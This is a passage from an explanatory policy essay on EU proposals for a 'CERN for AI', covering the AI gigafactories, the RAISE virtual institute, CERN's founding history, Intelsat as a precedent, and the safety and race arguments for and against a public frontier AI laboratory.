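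Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in July 2024 in her political guidelines for a second term. She promised a European AI Research Council in which Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". CFG read this as support for a "CERN for AI". But a research council could also be a committee that awards grants, and she did not say it would have laboratories.

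In a speech in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen applied the comparison to computing rather than research. She announced a public-private partnership to build AI gigafactories, which she said would be "akin to" CERN. Hogan reported that the partnership would get €20 billion in EU funding, as part of a €200 billion investment in AI from the EU, industry and other sources.

Max Reddel, CFG's director for advanced AI, told Hogan the sum was "very promising" but asked where the gigafactories would be and how they would be run. Kimmo Koski, who heads Finland's national computing centre, thought the EU should make better use of its existing supercomputing partnership. A gigafactory on its own is a place where other people train models, with no scientific programme. CAIRNE, which has six criteria for a real "CERN for AI", accuses the Commission of misusing the name.

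The Commission did not open the bidding until 30 July 2026. It is seeking up to seven sites, more than it first planned, after strong interest from potential bidders the year before, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of the largest data centre now running in the EU.

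The money is much less certain than the 2025 announcement suggested. The EU and its member states would together contribute about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes that private investors will add another €20 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of this was committed when the bidding opened. The chips would still come from American companies, although the Commission describes the gigafactories as a way to depend less on the United States.

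The Commission wants the sites to be working by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That is late by industry standards. Elon Musk's xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024, when CFG wrote its first report, although the chips of 2028 should be much faster. There is no sign that the Commission has picked any winners. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, still called the gigafactories "future" in *User Forum Webinar* (2026), its notice for a webinar on 4 November 2026.

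### RAISE, the virtual institute

The research half of von der Leyen's promise became RAISE. The Commission launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 and called it a "virtual institute" (European Commission, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025). A month earlier, EURAXESS, the EU's website for researchers, had described the plan as a "CERN for AI" (*€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27*, 2025).

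RAISE has two parts. In "AI in science", researchers apply AI to problems such as cancer treatment. In "science for AI", they study AI itself. RAISE is closer to the advisers' distributed institute than to anything CFG proposed, because researchers stay at their own institutions and the Commission connects and funds them.

The pilot gets €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. That is about 0.3% of CFG's estimate for a frontier laboratory. Another €600 million from Horizon Europe is meant to give scientists access to the gigafactories, which have not been built yet.

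The call for proposals on the science of AI is the part of RAISE most like a new laboratory. The Commission asks for a consortium of leading AI research institutes that already have their own buildings and a significant number of research teams, according to CORDIS's *Apply AI* page. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* listing gives the budget as €17 million. This would pay for a respectable joint research project, but not for training a frontier model.

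The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) saw RAISE as a chance to get much of what it wanted. Before the launch, CFG asked the Commission to make RAISE the research hub of a "CERN for AI" in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. Under this plan, RAISE would have a central site with its own staff, legal independence from the Commission, competitive salaries and first claim on the public share of the gigafactories' computing time. Its scientists would develop general-purpose European models, and could start on smaller machines and rented computers while they waited for the gigafactories. The Commission chose the virtual institute instead, but could still add a central site later.

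In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase. The Commission was recruiting scientists for an academic advisory board, with applications open until 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Dataconomy reported that the Commission plans to fund RAISE in the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The member states would have to agree to that budget unanimously, then decide whether to pay for a laboratory or keep the network.

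## Would CERN's design work for AI?

CAIRNE complains that the European Commission took the name "CERN for AI" and left out what made CERN succeed. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of its board, make the case in an article that draws on a CAIRNE report of December 2025, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). They credit CERN's success to six attributes:

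1. An international treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. No company, single country or outside body such as the Commission controls it, and its money is public.
3. Each member state sends a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body.
4. Funding is substantial and stable enough for projects that last decades.
5. People, money and equipment are in one place.
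6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time, then take what they have learned back home.

This is a slightly idealised picture. CERN may accept private gifts, its Council still has to vote on each budget, and a member state can leave. But the description is broadly right, and the Commission's two programmes look very different. Hoos and Irgens criticise the gigafactories and the Commission's calls for research on AI in science without going through the list point by point. The comparison comes out like this:

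| CERN | AI gigafactories | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty between states | EU regulation, amended in January 2026 to allow them | Commission programme |
| Independent of companies and the Commission | Private companies lead, with public support | The Commission runs it, with advice from academics |
| Scientific and political delegates | No equivalent announced | Scientists on an advisory board, but no paired national delegates announced |
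| Stable long-term money | About €10 billion of public money planned, of which only about €1 billion was committed in July 2026 | €107 million for the pilot, then whatever the next EU budget provides |
| One main site | Up to seven sites | No central site |
| Scientists come and go | Computing time, not research posts | Researchers collaborate from their own institutions |

Money is probably the most serious gap. In October 2026 a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists warned EU leaders in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) that what is not secured in the 2028–2034 budget "will not exist before 2035." CERN's members also argue about money, but they do not have to decide every seven years whether the laboratory should continue.

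The Commission does not appear to have answered Hoos and Irgens directly. It argues publicly that Europe's main problem is a shortage of computing power, not the lack of an institute. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* page argues that public money can reduce the risk for private investors, and that large, predictable orders will help European chip designers. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. When Ursula von der Leyen called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", she was talking about access to computing power, which she promised to all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025).

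This does resemble CERN, which also builds machines that outsiders use. The Commission has some reason to prefer a network for RAISE. Physicists have to share a site because a collider can't be split between universities, but AI researchers can use a data centre remotely. The case for a single AI site therefore has to rest on the benefits of researchers working in the same place. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* argues that a network cannot manage the huge training runs behind frontier models, because these need a team that works closely together and fixes problems fast. This is plausible, and the leading companies work this way. The argument is weaker for research on theory or on AI in medicine, which are a large part of RAISE's purpose.

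It is also hard to know which of the six attributes mattered, because CERN is a single case and had all of them. Others have copied CERN with some success, including the SESAME laboratory in Jordan, but SESAME is also an accelerator centre. The fusion project ITER has a treaty, public money and a single site, but is many years late.

### Competing with companies

An AI laboratory would compete with some of the richest companies in the world, whereas no company competes with CERN to find new particles, because there is no market for them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station all have fixed costs too high for a single university, and in some cases for a single country. This is the basic reason to share a laboratory, and it also applies to frontier AI, where the sums are much larger.

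CERN spent about 1.4 billion Swiss francs in 2025. CFG's plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That implies costs of about $21 billion in three months. At that rate, OpenAI spends roughly as much in a week as CERN does in a year, and would spend the equivalent of CFG's three-year budget in less than six months.

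A public laboratory wouldn't need to match all of this, because OpenAI's costs include running its products for a huge number of customers. It might not need to match the computing power either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time.

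One gigafactory could do that quickly. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If training runs at 40% of the peak, the site performs 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

So the cost of a single training run need not exclude a public laboratory. It would be harder for the laboratory to know which algorithms to use, because companies keep many of their best ones secret. It would have to rediscover them or hire people who know them. Finding better algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to run a great many experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures make CFG's budget look less inadequate than the comparison with OpenAI does, but they don't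 show that it would be enough.

CFG proposes that the laboratory make something different from what the leading companies make. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki argue that these companies put much more effort into making models capable than into making them safe, so a public institution could overtake them on trustworthiness. To attract good staff, they would recruit prominent researchers in the hope that others would follow, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

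They also wanted Europe to be competitive by 2026, with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. The Commission now expects construction of the first gigafactory to start in 2027. A laboratory that starts late can recover if it works on neglected problems, but it will find it much harder to catch up with companies that are trying to build the same thing.

CFG and CAIRNE also want different institutions. In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) call for a public-private body, arguing that companies are best at developing products quickly. In their other article, they propose that the participating governments and companies share dividends from the models the body sells. Hoos and Irgens think CERN works partly because private interests have no say in its decisions, but shareholders in an AI laboratory would surely want a say.

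### Why CERN has no reactor

AI has obvious military uses, while CERN does no military work and publishes its results. But nuclear physics also had obvious military uses in 1950, so how governments came to share a laboratory for it may be relevant to AI.

Konrad Seifert has written a revisionist account of CERN's founding, partly to defend CFG's plan against a critic. Accounts usually begin with Louis de Broglie's message to the 1949 conference, but Seifert plays down de Broglie's role and gives most of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi. In Seifert's version, the American physicist Isidor Rabi took up Amaldi's idea because it served the United States. A shared laboratory without reactors would tie West Germany to its neighbours, produce science that Americans could use and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert suggests the laboratory may have delayed the French bomb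 by two to ten years. He labels the piece "~propaganda" and says it rests on about 20 hours of research and much inference.

Much of this is right. The historian John Krige, who co-wrote the main history of CERN's origins, also treats American foreign policy as central to its founding. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), he writes that Rabi got the State Department's authorisation before proposing regional laboratories at UNESCO's Florence meeting in June 1950. Rabi wanted West Germany included, in line with the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. The United States also stood to benefit scientifically, because it was about to move many of its physicists onto the hydrogen bomb and could use European discoveries in basic physics while they were busy.

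Rabi firmly opposed a reactor because he thought atomic power would divide the partners, each of which would want to protect its industry and its private dealings with Washington. Krige (2005) explains in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that the French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, which would have kept West Germany out.

Seifert's estimate of the delay to the French bomb, however, is best treated as a guess. Krige does not mention a delay in either article, and it is not clear how CERN would have caused one, since France had its own atomic energy commission and could build reactors without CERN.

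Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, also disputed the credit given to Rabi, objecting that he had mostly summed up what Europeans were already trying to do. In *Cern's Early History Revisited*, Schopper (2005) points to Amaldi and several other physicists, and to the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, who brought politicians together at Lausanne. Krige replied that he had never meant to assign credit. The two accounts are largely compatible, since Europeans had the idea and did the work, and Rabi showed them that the United States would not oppose it.

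This history poses a problem for advocates of a "CERN for AI". CERN's founders avoided having to get governments to share a militarily sensitive technology by choosing a part of physics that was expensive and prestigious but had little direct military or industrial use. They left the rest to national programmes. They also had the support of the United States, which a European laboratory set up to end dependence on American AI could not count on.

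Little in frontier AI seems to resemble a particle accelerator. General-purpose models are valuable to companies and armies because they are general. Safety research is probably the closest match, since most governments would gain from reliable AI whoever invented the methods. But safety researchers need access to powerful models, and some of what they learn will make those models more useful.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier also looked at CERN's history and what sets particle physics apart, and concluded that a "CERN for AI" was unlikely to work. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically assesses the state of climate science. Experts would meet at fixed intervals and agree on what AI can do and what risks it poses. Such a body would be far cheaper and would suit a field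 whose researchers are spread around the world. But it would not build or test anything itself, and AI changes so fast that a report could be out of date before the experts agreed on it.

### Openness and secrecy

An AI laboratory could copy CERN's ban on military work, but it could not control how armies or criminals used the models and methods it published. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues considered a joint laboratory that would build frontier models and share the benefits. They were unsure whether it could develop technology powerful enough to matter and still keep dangerous systems from spreading.

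This problem is worse if Kaplan is right that better algorithms account for most of the recent progress. A laboratory that published its best algorithms would give away its most valuable asset, and competitors could use them at once. CERN doesn't face this risk when it publishes a measurement of the Higgs boson.

CFG would deal with this by setting tiers of access and keeping the most sensitive work in-house. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers some support, suggesting that one large project may be more efficient to secure than many scattered ones. But a single project with staff from 30 countries would be a very attractive target for spies.

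Tiers would also undo part of CERN's design. Hoos and Irgens praise CERN for sending scientists home with new knowledge, which would count as a leak in a secret programme. The open tier could still do this, but the closed one would look more like a weapons laboratory or an AI company.

### A treaty takes years

Seifert counts almost four and a half years from de Broglie's message in December 1949 to the ratification of CERN's treaty. The treaty came into force in September 1954, nearly five years after the message. The provisional council began work in 1952, so planning did not have to wait for the treaty, but five years is still a very long time in AI.

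The joint undertaking that CFG proposes would save years, and a legal analysis that CFG commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit, supports the choice. But a joint undertaking would make the laboratory an EU body, which Hoos and Irgens don't want. They call for a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to act on their own, but don't say how it could move faster than CERN's founders did.

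Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, is a more useful precedent for moving quickly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as a model for an American-led project to build AGI. The US Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, and the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia two years later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the globe by 1969.

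Intelsat moved quickly because a small group negotiated and put off the hardest questions. The United States got the control it wanted at the start, and in return promised to renegotiate later, when it expected its allies to be stronger. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the US share of the vote at 40%.

Unlike at CERN, votes depended on use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

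Intelsat also left most of the technical work to companies. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and put the development of the satellites out to competitive tender. Members invested money and received a return, along with free access to the inventions. This arrangement suits a commercial technology better than CERN's does. The United States also seems very unlikely to join an AGI project in which its vote counted for no more than Estonia's.

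Forethought does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, or that governments should build AGI together at all. It lists several differences between satellites and AGI. AGI would matter far more to the military, which would make the United States less willing to share it. In the 1960s the US government controlled all the rockets, whereas today companies own nearly all the advanced chips. The United States also relies on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, especially on the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC for chipmaking. This gives those allies more bargaining power but could slow the talks.

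The biggest difficulty may be getting the United States to accept the same bargain. It gave up later influence over Intelsat because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. If American leaders expect AGI to widen their country's lead, they have much less reason to agree. Intelsat also offers little to Europeans who want a "CERN for AI" so that they can depend less on the United States, since it began as an American project with allied shareholders.

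### Would another laboratory speed up the race?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea on safety grounds. It says that merging the leading companies' AI projects and imposing a pause might reduce the danger, but that the companies would never agree to it. Governments might pay for a new laboratory to try to catch up, but this would do little for safety. The essay calls instead for an international treaty with "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then for an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and verifies that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

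The argument depends on the essay's stated premise that the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will, not of research. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliable has more reason to want a laboratory. Enforcement and a laboratory are compatible, since inspectors would need good tests, which a public laboratory could develop.

Critics also worry that another developer would push the others to go faster. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that a European laboratory would be hopelessly behind, since a competitor that companies can ignore gives them little reason to hurry. The danger would grow if the laboratory succeeded or published methods that helped others speed up.

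Reddel and Pataki reply that an institution working for society rather than shareholders would avoid many of the competitive pressures that companies face. That might make the laboratory more careful, though they also want it to pay dividends and win Europe a large share of the market. The laboratory's caution would not slow down OpenAI or Google.

Forethought argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that most of the benefit comes from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and that also stops the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly would end the race if governments could enforce it. They would have to stop the world's most valuable companies from doing their main work, and either get China to agree or stay far enough ahead of it. Neither CAIRNE nor CFG is asking for such a monopoly.
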